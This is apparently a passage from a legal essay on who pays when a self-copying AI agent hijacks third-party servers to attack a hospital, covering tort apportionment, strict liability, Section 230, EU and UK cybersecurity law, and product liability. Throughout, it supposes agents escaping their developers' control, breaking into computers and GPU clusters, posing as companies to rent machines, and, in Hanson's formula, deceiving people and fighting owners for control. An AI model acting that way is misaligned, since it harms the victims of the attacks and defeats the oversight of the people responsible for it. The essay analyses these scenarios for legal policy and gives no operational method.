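
Suppose an agent attacks a hospital through 200 hijacked computers and does $10 million of harm. Suppose also that all 200 operators were careless, and a court holds that each of them caused the whole loss. The court then has to decide how much the hospital can collect from each operator.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. If the shares are equal, that is $50,000 per operator. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full $10 million from any one operator, but no more than that in total. An operator that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution.

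| Rule | Operators able to pay | Each of them ends up paying | Hospital collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal several shares | All 200 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Equal several shares | One | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Several shares, with 80% assigned to a deployer nobody can find | One | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several | All 200 | $50,000, after contribution | $10 million |
| Joint and several | One | $10 million | $10 million |

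If only one operator is solvent, someone has to absorb the $9.95 million that the other 199 should have paid. The hospital bears that loss under several liability, while the solvent operator bears it under joint and several liability. Supporters of the joint rule say that a careless party should bear the loss before an innocent one does. That is a good argument when there are two or three defendants, but the rule looks harsh when an operator that supplied half a per cent of the machines pays 200 times its share because it happened to have money or insurance.

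Several liability has a practical weakness too. The hospital would have to find and sue 200 operators, perhaps in dozens of countries, and many of the claims could cost more than $50,000 to pursue. Even if every operator were solvent, the hospital would probably collect far less than $10 million.

Equal shares are also a simplification. A court dividing damages by fault would normally assign nothing to operators that had taken reasonable care. If only 60 of the 200 had been careless, and nobody else was at fault, each of the 60 would owe about $167,000. If the hospital was 20 per cent to blame because of its weak security, the operators' total would fall to $8 million.

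Robertson notes that many American jurisdictions have limited or abolished joint and several liability, often by capping what some defendants owe at their share of the fault. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses but not for harms such as pain and suffering. The same attack could therefore leave an operator owing $10 million in one state and $50,000 in another.

### The developer's share and the AI's share

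An operator that has paid the hospital could seek contribution from the agent's developer. In the Indian Express explainer, an expert compares this to the sale of a faulty product, where the homeowner sues the shop and the shop sues the manufacturer. The operator is in a slightly weaker position than the shop, which knows who supplied its goods. The operator would have to identify the developer, show that the developer was legally responsible for the hospital's loss, and collect the money.

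If all of that were possible, the hospital would probably have sued the developer in the first place. A contribution claim is therefore least useful in the cases where operator liability matters most. It could still help when the developer comes forward after the hospital has won. OpenAI, for example, came forward five days after Hugging Face announced its breach.

The agent's share is harder to allocate. A jury might reasonably think the agent was 80 per cent responsible for an attack it planned and carried out, but nobody can collect damages from an agent. The court could leave the agent out and divide the whole $10 million among the operators, who would owe $50,000 each. It could assign the agent's 80 per cent to the developer or deployer, which would cut each operator's share to $10,000 and work well if that company can pay. Or it could give the agent a share that nobody has to pay, and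 the hospital would then lose $8 million even if every operator could pay. Letting a developer benefit from the last option would defeat much of the purpose of AB 316, so a California court would have good reason to refuse it.

Treating the agent as a person could also hurt operators. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's separate Restatement on apportionment, a defendant who carelessly fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is jointly liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. If that rule applied to the agent's attack, the operator with a $10,000 share could owe $8.01 million. To avoid this, the operator would have to argue that the agent was incapable of intending anything, which would contradict any argument it had made earlier in the trial that the agent's deliberate choice relieved it of blame.

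## Liability without fault

Suppose the accounting firm had installed every fix on the day it came out, and the agent had got in through an unknown flaw in the portal. If the firm's other precautions were reasonable too, the hospital would lose a negligence claim and could recover its $3 million only under some form of strict liability. Without a statute creating the any-harm rule, the hospital would have to rely on older doctrines about escapes from land, abnormally dangerous activities and wild animals. Courts developed those doctrines for people who chose to keep or do something dangerous, whereas the firm chose only to run a server, which the agent entered without permission.

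### Reservoirs, gas taps and burglars

The rule about escapes comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Mill owners had hired contractors to build a reservoir near a neighbour's coal mine. The water broke through disused shafts under the reservoir and flooded the mine. The mill owners had not been careless themselves, but they still had to pay. Under the rule, a person who "for his own purposes, brings on his land and collects and keeps there" something likely to cause harm if it escapes must keep it in at his own risk. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

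Even if the firm kept its server in its own office, the hospital would struggle to identify what had escaped. The firm never brought in or collected the agent, and the server it did bring in never left the office. The rule fits a rented virtual machine even less well, because the building company then occupies the land rather than the firm.

The rule also has an exception for sabotage. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), somebody had plugged the waste pipes of a washbasin in a Melbourne office building and left the tap running overnight. The water did £156 of damage to a tenant's stock two floors below. The Privy Council held that the landlord owed nothing, because an occupier who is not at fault does not have to pay for a third person's malicious act, and because an ordinary water supply was not the special, dangerous use of land that *Rylands* required. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a householder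 would have to pay for an explosion after a burglar broke in and left a gas tap open.

The fully patched firm is in much the same position as that householder. The hospital probably couldn't defeat this defence by arguing that an AI agent is not a malicious *person*, because the judges relied on an earlier opinion in a flood case, which excused a defendant when the harm came from "an agent he cannot control". That phrase covers a burglar and an AI system equally well. The judges also approved a judgment that left open whether an occupier might be liable after learning of a faulty pipe and doing nothing, so an operator that ignored the hospital's complaint would have a weaker defence.

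LawTeacher's case summary *Rickards v Lothian*, updated in March 2026, treats the decision as good law in England. In a podcast that accompanies a textbook, Brennan notes that some think *Rylands* matters little in practice today, because negligence, nuisance and environmental statutes now cover many of the same cases.

### Whether a GPU cluster is like a store of explosives

The American doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities does not depend on anything escaping from land. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), which Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces, applies to anyone who "carries on" such an activity and covers the physical harm that results. The activity has to meet both of these conditions:

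- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

One of the law school's hypothetical examples is a farmer who burns off straw. Even with every reasonable precaution, such fires spread to neighbouring land about 10 per cent of the time.

Running an ordinary web server meets neither condition. Servers are common, and a hijacked one seldom injures anyone or destroys property. Much of the hospital's $3 million would probably fall outside section 20 anyway, because lost revenue on its own is not physical harm.

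The common-usage condition is controversial. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, explains that the Restatement justifies it partly by reciprocity, since when most people drive, they impose much the same risk on one another. The hospital and the accounting firm also impose similar risks on each other, because each runs servers that an agent could use against the other. Shavell (2024) calls the condition a serious mistake because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous. Shavell (2018) found that only the United States used it to limit strict liability. Abolishing it would not help the hospital much, because the hospital would still have to show that running a server is highly dangerous.

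A large GPU cluster is a better candidate. Few organisations run one, so the risk is much less reciprocal, although an operator could reply that many people use services that depend on such clusters. The danger is harder to establish, because a cluster hurts no one unless it is hijacked, and there is no record outside tests of an AI system breaking into one and running a copy of itself there. The hospital would also have to show that the risk remains high when *everyone* takes care, including the developer, the deployer and the hospital itself. If better conduct by the developer would remove most of the danger, the cluster does not meet this condition.

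Some courts still use the older six-factor test in the Restatement (Second). Its factors include the likelihood of great harm and whether the activity suits its location (Sykes 2007, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*). Another is the activity's value to the community, which would favour the operator of a cluster that hospitals and universities rely on. Simons notes that the newer Restatement deliberately dropped this factor.

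An operator can't avoid liability merely by showing that the agent was an intruder. On 7 December 1973, according to the Alaska Supreme Court (1978), criminals blew up a store of explosives in the suburbs north of Anchorage. LexPlug's *Yukon Equipment, Inc. v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Co* reports that intruders had broken into the store at least six times before. The court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable, because a crime of this kind was not extraordinary enough to relieve them of liability.

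A different court reached the opposite result in a case about stolen dynamite, which Casebriefs summarises. The dynamite exploded at the plaintiff's house nearly three weeks after the theft and more than 100 miles away. The court declined to treat all dynamite storage as ultrahazardous and held that the theft relieved the defendants of liability. That reasoning is hard to apply to a hijacked cluster, because the cluster never leaves its operator's premises and the operator could switch it off at any time.

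The burglars in Anchorage and the one who left the gas tap open were all uninvited, but explosives are dangerous enough for their keeper to bear the risk of burglary, and a household gas supply isn't. The hospital would therefore have to persuade a court that the cluster, and not just the agent, was the dangerous thing. That may become easier if agents that take control of clusters prove able to kill people. On the evidence so far, a cluster looks more like a household gas supply than like explosives.

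How a court classifies the agent could matter here as well. Tort Law's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) says that strict liability for a dangerous activity survives when an animal, a force of nature or another person's careless conduct triggers the harm. The Restatement (Second) takes no position on intentional acts, so an operator whose cluster did count as abnormally dangerous would want the court to treat the agent as an intentional wrongdoer.

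### Keeping a wild animal and having one move in

Section 22 makes the "owner or possessor" of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The keeper of a pet bear has to pay when it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. For other animals, section 23 imposes strict liability only if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal was abnormally dangerous.

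*Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016) applies this distinction to AI. Courts might treat a risky system such as an autonomous weapon like a wolf, and one with a good safety record like a chihuahua. Either way, any liability would fall on the AI's owner. The accounting firm doesn't own the agent, and although a copy may be on its disk, it is odd to say the firm possesses something it doesn't know is there.

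The law treats landowners differently when wild animals arrive by themselves. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Belhumeur v. Zilm* (2008), wild bees nesting in a tree on the Zilms' land attacked a neighbour on his own property. The neighbour said he had warned Jason Zilm about the bees, and that Zilm had agreed to remove the tree but never did. The court still found the Zilms not liable, even in negligence, because landowners are not liable for native wild animals unless they have taken possession or control of them. It mentioned a further exception for landowners who introduce a foreign species. The court said that making landowners deal with every native animal, plant and insect that might harm a neighbour would be an enormous burden.

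Other authorities take a similar approach. In *Hillis v. McCall*, a brown recluse spider bit a man in a house he had entered at the owner's request, and the Texas Supreme Court held that the owner owed him no duty, according to Justia's *Hillis v. McCall (Opinion)*. Conservation Handbooks' *Trespass by wild animals* gives an exception for landowners who bring in more wild animals than their land can reasonably hold.

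The operator of a server that an agent has broken into is much more like the Zilms than the owner of the bear. The operator didn't acquire the agent, gets nothing from it and may not know about it. But unlike bees, which would nest in trees whether or not anybody owned the land, an agent can get into a server only because somebody built the server, connected it to the internet and chose the software. The operator can also reinstall the software or switch off the machine more easily than most landowners can get rid of every spider. These differences are good reasons to expect reasonable care from operators, but they don't make the operator the agent's keeper.

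New Hampshire similarly distinguishes animals from trees. In *Linda Pesaturo v. Robbin Kinne*, a neighbour sued over falling pine limbs, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the bee decision did not settle her negligence claim. New Hampshire Municipal Association's *Road agents take note* describes the result as a new liability rule for decayed or defective trees. An unpatched server resembles a decayed tree because the defect is in the defendant's own property.

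Some operators come close to being keepers. A cluster operator that finds a copy of a powerful model running on its machines, and keeps it to study or sells its services instead of deleting it, has taken control of the agent. The security company whose scanner ran Claude's malicious package may be another example, because it deliberately brings in suspicious software for its own purposes and tries to contain it. If such software escaped and physically damaged a stranger's equipment, the stranger would have a far better strict-liability argument than the hospital has against the accounting firm.

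The developer is more obviously a keeper. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *King v. Blue Mountain Forest Ass'n* (1956), a company had stocked a fenced park of about 25,000 acres with wild boar from Germany. Some escaped from 1938 onward and bred outside, and neighbours complained of damage to their land and crops. The court let them sue for trespass without alleging negligence, whether the damage was done by the escaped boar or their offspring. It cited a suggestion that responsibility for a foreign species should last until somebody else takes permanent control of the animal. Applying that suggestion to an AI system that copies itself would leave the developer responsible for copies on hijacked machines, unless an operator found one and decided to keep it.

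The boar had a known importer, but an untethered agent may be more like Florida's Burmese pythons, which probably descend from pets that unknown owners released. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) compares these pythons to AI-controlled machines that their owners abandon, and warns that there may be nobody to sue. Florida requires licenses to keep and breed certain exotic species, and pays hunters to remove pythons. A government could likewise pay to have rogue agents found and removed, without charging the people whose computers they had entered.

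### Porcaro's "hosting provider"

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argued in Tech Policy Press on 29 July 2026 that advanced AI is itself ultrahazardous, an older word for abnormally dangerous. AI developers describe their models as increasingly good at breaking into computers, and no guardrail is perfect. Some risk to digital infrastructure therefore remains no matter how careful everyone is, as with blasting and nuclear waste. Porcaro suggests that a "hosting provider" and a model user might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using a model.

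This is probably not a proposal to charge the operators of hijacked hosts, though it could be read as one. Porcaro does not define "hosting provider". The best clue to its meaning is a reference to a scam that depends partly on "cloud-hosted inference", which means running a model on a cloud company's computers to get its output. That suggests a business that knowingly runs models or rents out machines for them. Porcaro also writes that penalties would keep AI companies from passing their costs on to society, an aim that has little to do with an accounting firm whose computers are hijacked. An operator with a stolen copy of a model on its cluster is literally hosting the model, but it has not agreed to provide anything. If the agent only relays traffic through a server, the server's operator isn't hosting a model at all.

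Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. Courts might extend it, most plausibly where a cyberattack causes physical harm, and state legislatures could enact their own version. A patient injured by the hospital attack would therefore have a stronger claim than the hospital.

Common usage is another difficulty, which the essay doesn't discuss. Porcaro writes that companies use large models for "mundane corporate work", and a defendant could quote this as evidence that using them is ordinary. Testing a model's hacking ability with few safeguards is much less ordinary, so the argument is stronger against OpenAI's conduct in July than against AI in general.

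### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes a formula for damages. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. No court could award damages after that, so Hanson would penalise near misses, and charge more the closer they come. Liability would be strict because nobody knows what adequate care looks like. The damages would be:

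D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers would choose M, a fixed amount above zero, and F, a multiplier above one. N is the number of these conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was self-improving, was agentic, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property that did not belong to its owners.

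Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2. The hospital's loss makes H $3 million. N is 3 because the AI was agentic, could do many kinds of task and, if unauthorised use counts as theft, stole the use of the accounting firm's server. The damages are therefore $4 million × 2³, or $32 million. Negligent monitoring by the AI's owner would raise them to $64 million, and meeting all eight conditions would raise them to just over $1 billion.

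In Hanson's list, the "owner" who pays is always the owner of the AI. The firm whose server the AI stole is therefore one of the AI's victims, and its clean-up costs would presumably count towards H. If the formula were applied to that firm as the operator, the theft of its own server would absurdly double its bill from $16 million to $32 million.

The extra damages are partly meant to make up for harms that go unpunished. Hanson would also require people at substantial risk of liability to carry insurance, which would help if the owner couldn't otherwise pay. Neither measure helps a victim who can't find an owner. A later note suggests paying most of the extra money to a much wider group than the victims, so even if the hospital's claim succeeded, it would receive far less than $32 million.

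### Making careful operators pay

None of the older doctrines gives the hospital a good claim against the firm whose computers were fully patched, so a legislature would have to create one. The best reason to create one is that judges and juries are bad at assessing computer security. Porcaro makes this point about AI models, where a negligence trial might depend on cutting-edge research, and it applies to servers too. Under strict liability, nobody would have to decide whether two months was too long to leave a fix uninstalled, or estimate the probability of a hijacking.

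Besides rewarding precautions that no court would demand, a strict rule would affect whether people engage in an activity at all, and how much. Negligence law hardly touches these decisions, and Simons explains that courts are poorly placed to judge them. For example, a court is unlikely to call a schoolteacher negligent for keeping an old chemistry wiki online, but if she had to pay for any harm done from it, she might well decide it was no longer worth running. How much operators would change their behavior is an economic question.

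Strict liability would make trials only somewhat simpler. Under section 25 of the Restatement, a victim's own carelessness reduces its damages even in a strict-liability claim, so the firm could ask the court to examine the hospital's security. Expert witnesses would then argue about the hospital's computers instead of the firm's.

The main objection to the any-harm rule is that it makes one victim of a crime pay for the harm the criminal did to another. The Anchorage decision shows that American law sometimes accepts this, but the companies in that case had chosen to store explosives, while the accounting firm had chosen only to have a website. If no reasonable precaution would have kept the agent out, the firm can avoid liability only by giving up its server. The hospital also runs servers, so it could be the defendant in a later case.

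The objection is less persuasive for a large GPU cluster. Its operator earns money from an unusual concentration of computing power and can probably buy insurance, while strangers bear some of the risk without sharing the profit. Even so, the operator may have done nothing wrong. A legislature worried mainly about proof could presume that the operator of a hijacked cluster had been careless and let it use its records to show otherwise. Simons prefers this kind of solution when evidence of carelessness has disappeared, because strict liability would also exclude good evidence that the defendant took care. An operator that had installed every fix and kept its logs would have a defence, while one that couldn't say how the agent got in would probably have to pay.

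## Immunities and security duties already in statute

A legislature that wanted to make operators liable, or to presume them careless, would have to reconcile the new rule with existing statutes. Some protect companies from lawsuits over what other people do with their computers. Others require companies to secure those computers, usually with fines rather than damages as the penalty.

### Section 230 and the program that froze a computer

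Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is the main American immunity for internet companies. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating the provider or user of an interactive computer service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Someone defamed on a social network therefore generally has to sue the author, not the network.

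An interactive computer service is any service that gives multiple users access to a server, so a cloud provider qualifies. The accounting firm may also qualify because its clients log in to its portal. Even if it doesn't, it is a user of the cloud provider's service. The harder questions are whether an attack counts as "information" and whether the hospital's claim treats the defendant as the publisher of that information.

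A federal appeals court faced both questions in *Green v. America Online* (Rosenn, 2003). John Green alleged that another subscriber in an AOL chat room sent him a "punter", a program that froze his computer. He claimed he lost five hours of work, worth about $400, and said that AOL took no effective action after he reported the sender. Green argued that "information" means knowledge that people communicate, not an unseen signal that halts a machine. The court disagreed, partly because the dictionary definition includes a signal, and it dismissed his claim that AOL had carelessly failed to police its network.

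If a program that freezes a computer is information, the commands an agent uses to break into a hospital probably are too. Green wanted AOL to screen and remove what a subscriber sent, which the court considered a publisher's work. But the hospital complains that the accounting firm left a hole in its portal for two months, which the firm could have closed without looking at anybody's messages. Another appeals court used similar reasoning in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016). It let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used the site to find victims, because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anything. Section 230 is therefore probably a weak defence for a tenant that neglected its own security.

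Section 230 is a much better defence for a cloud provider that ignored a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online*, a man sued AOL for being slow to remove defamatory messages, and argued that Section 230 left companies liable once they had notice. The appeals court rejected that argument (Wilkinson 1997). On this reading, the hospital might recover nothing from the provider for the $1 million it lost after Thursday's complaint. A state could not solve the problem by passing its own notice rule, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so Congress would have to change the statute.

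The AOL decision about the punter may not remain good law. The same court has since held that the immunity does not cover a platform's own recommendation algorithm, and it acknowledged that this reasoning may be in tension with the AOL decision.

AI agents raise a problem that neither AOL case involved. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information provided by *another* content provider, which the statute defines as a person or entity at least partly responsible for creating the information. A human hacker is a person, but an agent is not, and it is an open question whether software can be an "entity." A court could treat the agent's developer or deployer as partly responsible for what the agent wrote, but it might be reluctant to do so if the agent had been copying itself for months. Read literally, the statute could then leave a cloud provider more exposed to liability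 for an untethered agent's attack than for a person's, which makes little sense as policy.

### Europe's rule about notice

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that store information for their customers, and the Act's recitals list cloud computing among these services. A host is not liable for what it stores as long as it does not know about illegal activity or content. When a victim seeks damages, awareness of facts that made the illegality apparent also counts as knowledge. A host that learns of the problem keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it.

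Article 6 does not create liability. If a host loses its protection, a victim still has to prove duty, carelessness and causation under national law. Article 6 is therefore weaker than the notice rule, which would create liability.

The Act also addresses two side effects of basing liability on knowledge. Article 8 forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor, which partly answers the surveillance objection. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its protection merely because it searched for illegal content in good faith, so it has less reason to avoid looking. However, a host that finds an intruder then knows about it and has to act.

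Article 6 was written for content like illegal web pages, and it fits a hijacked machine less well. It covers information that a host stores at the request of a "recipient of the service", which the Act defines as a natural or legal person. The agent on the accounting firm's virtual machine is neither, and the firm never asked the provider to store it. A strict court might conclude that Article 6 does not apply. It would be more practical to treat everything on the machine as stored for the firm, since a provider usually can't tell which files the tenant put there.

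The provider could also argue that the attack was traffic passing through its network, not information it stored. Article 4 protects companies that merely carry traffic, and a complaint does not end that protection. A court can, however, order the company to stop the traffic. The provider's liability after notice could therefore depend on whether a court looks at the agent's files or at its outgoing messages.

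### A cloud provider learns that an AI is on a customer's machine

Suppose the hospital and the cloud provider are both in the EU and a court applies Article 6. The hospital writes to the provider at noon on Thursday.

Running an AI model is legal, so telling a provider only that there is an AI on its server doesn't alert it to illegal activity. Under Article 16, a notice gives the provider knowledge if a diligent company could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The notice should explain what is illegal, identify exactly where it is and include the sender's contact details. It would help if the hospital added an extract from its logs and the exact times of the attack, because providers move internet addresses from one customer to another. The provider could then check its own traffic records without opening the firm's files. It wouldn't need to find out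 whether the intruder was an AI, because breaking into a hospital's systems is illegal either way.

The Act does not set a number of hours for "expeditiously." By comparison, a 2021 EU regulation requires hosts to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. An ongoing attack, proven by logs, seems to call for a response within hours. Forwarding the message to the accounting firm was a sensible first step, but probably not enough once the firm failed to respond. Waiting until Saturday would be very hard to defend.

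The provider's best option is usually to disconnect the machine from the network and keep its disk intact. That stops the attack, lets the firm recover its files and saves the evidence the hospital needs. But a notice about one address gives the provider knowledge of only one machine. An agent that spread as quickly as the one in the test by Air and colleagues could easily reach new machines faster than a victim could report their addresses one at a time.

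Suppose the provider misreads the times in the notice and disconnects an online shop that now uses the same address. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the provider to give the shop its reasons. Under Article 54, the shop can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, such as careless handling of the notice. The shop may also have a contract claim, but cloud contracts often let the provider suspend a customer it suspects of abuse and limit what it owes if it was wrong. The shop's position could be worse in the United States, where 47 U.S.C. § 230(c)(2) protects companies that restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable. A court would have to decide whether that protection covers disconnecting a machine that was never attacking anyone.

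How much the provider would owe the shop affects how carefully it checks. Let p be the probability that a complaint is accurate, H the damages for ignoring an accurate complaint, and W the cost of disconnecting an innocent customer. If the provider has to choose at once, disconnecting costs it less when:

p × H > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + H)

If H is €1 million and W is a €2,000 refund, the provider should disconnect any customer who is more than 0.2 per cent likely to be the source of an attack. If it would owe a wrongly disconnected customer €50,000 instead, the threshold rises only to 4.8 per cent. A customer's business rival or an AI agent could therefore get the customer disconnected with a moderately convincing fake complaint.

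One remedy would be to protect the provider for the few hours it needs to check a complaint, and to penalise people who knowingly send false ones. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to stop processing notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones, but this duty does not cover ordinary cloud hosts.

### Operators that already have to secure their computers

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and data centres. "Medium-sized" starts at roughly 50 staff or €10 million in annual turnover. Article 21 requires these organisations to take security measures in proportion to their size and risks, including handling incidents, keeping backups, fixing vulnerabilities, controlling access, training staff and checking suppliers. One stated purpose is to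 limit the effect of incidents on an organisation's customers and "on other services". The reference to other services is about the closest the directive comes to protecting people who have no dealings with the organisation.

A European Commission regulation of 2024 is more specific for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. It requires them to install security fixes within a reasonable time after release, and to record their reasons if they decide not to. The two-month delay would lead to much the same argument under that regulation as in a negligence trial, about whether the delay was reasonable.

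A directive binds companies only through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers an estimated 8,100 organisations plus government bodies, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). France's National Assembly voted for its version on 17 November 2026, but a joint committee of both houses still had to agree on the text, as ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports. The French law would apply to more than 18,000 companies. Fines could reach the higher of €10 million and 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for "essential" organisations, and the higher of €7 million and 1.4 per cent for "important" ones. Companies would have to give a first warning of a major incident within 24 hours.

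Britain still relies on regulations from 2018 that implemented an earlier EU directive. They cover cloud services, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres, to larger companies that manage other firms' IT, and to critical suppliers. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives the maximum fine for serious breaches as £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

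UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that the House of Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026. The House of Lords then changed it. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that peers defeated the government twice in October, once over regular reviews of whether the law is working. MPs debated the bill again in late November, when it had not yet become law.

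One of the late additions is an amendment on AI, which the government proposed on 19 October to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, with more detailed rules to follow (the date is from Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Miller's *Cyber security* reports that the new clause would let the government gather information about incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors its own AI agents, objects that a business can't lose oversight it never had. That objection applies even more strongly to the accounting firm, which did not know the agent existed. The clause seems to describe a deployer that loses control of its own agent, and it would produce information rather than compensation.

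The table applies both laws to the kinds of operator in the hospital example and the 2026 incidents, assuming each operator was in the relevant country.

| Operator | EU: NIS2 | UK: the 2018 regulations, with the bill's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small accounting firm | No | No |
| Its cloud provider | Yes, if at least medium-sized | Yes, if at least medium-sized |
| The company that owns the building | Yes, if at least medium-sized | Yes, if the computers can draw 1 megawatt or more |
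| A business with a GPU cluster for its own use | Not as a data centre | Yes, from 10 megawatts |
| A schoolteacher's wiki | No | No |

The British thresholds come from Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The higher one, 10 megawatts, leaves out some very capable clusters. A standard server with eight H100 processors draws about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power around 8,000 processors. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two H100s. A business could therefore own a cluster that could run almost 4,000 copies of that model and stay below the threshold, although the law might cover the business for some other reason.

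Hospitals are on the NIS2 list, so in this example the directive would regulate the victim and not the firm whose server attacked it. This is because NIS2 and the British bill are mainly meant to keep important services running, and a small server can be useful to an attacker even if no important service depends on it. Regulators enforce both laws, and neither expressly gives a downstream victim the right to sue.

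### Checking who rents a computer

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identities of foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider with a strong enough programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. No final rule appears to have followed, so providers do not yet have these duties.

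A final rule, like the proposals to register agents, would not address break-ins. It would apply awkwardly to an agent that rents a computer under a false identity, because the proposal divides customers into Americans and foreigners, and an untethered agent is neither. If the agent posed convincingly as a small company in Ohio, the provider might never apply the stricter checks. The federal government would enforce the rule with civil and criminal penalties, and the hospital would have no claim under it.

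*From Compute to Coercion*, the abstract of a proposed academic paper, suggests wider duties. Governments would require cloud and compute providers to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activities and suspend access in defined cases. The duties would be heavier for providers that knew more about the danger or had more control over the machines. The paper is about hostile operations between states that fall short of war, and it does not claim that international law already imposes such a general duty on companies. The record-keeping duty may be the most useful part for a private victim, who could use the records to find out whom to sue.

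### Using a broken statute to prove negligence

A statute that only a regulator can enforce may still help a victim win a negligence case. Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), breaking a statute without an excuse is negligence if the statute is designed to prevent the kind of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it is designed to protect. The Washington court applied this reasoning to the truck driver who left the key in the switch. Under this rule, the victim doesn't have to argue about the cost of the precaution, but still has to prove that the breach caused the loss. Some states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence, which a jury can reject.

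The hospital would have the most trouble meeting the condition about the victim. Many American accounting firms have a security duty because the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule covers businesses that prepare tax returns. But the rule protects information about a firm's own customers, so the hospital probably could not rely on it in a negligence claim, although a client whose tax records leaked could try.

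The newer European laws raise the same question. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* describes the bill's purpose as protecting services the public relies on, including electricity, water and the National Health Service. That helps a hospital show that it belongs to the protected group. A cloud provider could still reply that its duty is to keep its own service running, not to stop intruders from using it against others. A victim has a better answer under NIS2, which mentions "other services".

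Not all national courts would use this test. Under section 823(2) of Germany's civil code, a person who culpably breaks a law that protects others must compensate them. This can cover purely financial losses, which German negligence law otherwise mostly excludes, so it would help the hospital if German courts accepted the NIS2 duties as protective. English courts ask whether Parliament meant to let individuals sue for the breach, and tend to decide that it did not when a statute has its own regulator and fines.

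### Ohio's safe harbour

Following a security standard doesn't automatically protect an operator from a negligence claim, but several American states have made it a defence in some cases. A rule that protects defendants who meet stated conditions is called a safe harbour.

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 was the first of these laws. It gives a business a complete defence if somebody sues it over a data breach and alleges poor security. To qualify, the business must have a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The programme can be in proportion to the size of the business, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

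The business also has to follow its own programme. If the accounting firm had promised in writing to install fixes within 14 days, it would struggle to use the defence after a two-month delay. The law does not require a business to have a programme, but a business without one cannot use the defence.

The Ohio defence would be of little use against the hospital anyway. It covers claims about a "data breach", which the statute defines as unauthorised access to personal or restricted information that the business owns or licenses. The accounting firm neither owns nor licenses the hospital's patient records. If the agent only took the hospital's booking system offline, it might not have breached anyone's data. The firm could use the defence if its own clients sued over tax records stolen in the same break-in, but it could still be exposed to claims from outsiders such as the hospital.

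Other states have narrower or different protections. Connecticut's law blocks only punitive damages, and so does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee's 2024 law uses the broader term "cybersecurity event", which appears to include misuse of a computer system and might therefore cover a hijacked host. But it applies only to class actions, so it would not apply to a suit brought by a single hospital.

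A legislature that adopted the weak-security rule could add a safe harbour from liability for harm to strangers. Operators would then know in advance what they had to do, rather than waiting for a jury to decide. The legislature would have to choose a suitable standard, because a programme to keep data confidential may do nothing to stop a hijacked server from attacking other computers.

### Defective software and the Product Liability Directive

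The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for harm from defective products, and it expressly includes software. The "economic operators" it covers are manufacturers, importers, distributors and others in the supply chain. The accounting firm only uses the portal software, so it is not one of them. It could become one only by doing something like substantially modifying the software and supplying it to others.

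The maker of the portal is a more natural defendant. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how safe the public is entitled to expect it to be, taking into account any safety-related cybersecurity requirements. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but here it supplied the update two months before the attack. A claimant would argue that the portal was already defective when the firm bought it. The maker would respond that people can expect prompt fixes but not flawless software. Courts have not had time to settle this question.

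Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. The hospital therefore cannot use it to recover any of its $3 million, but a patient injured because the attack delayed an operation could claim.

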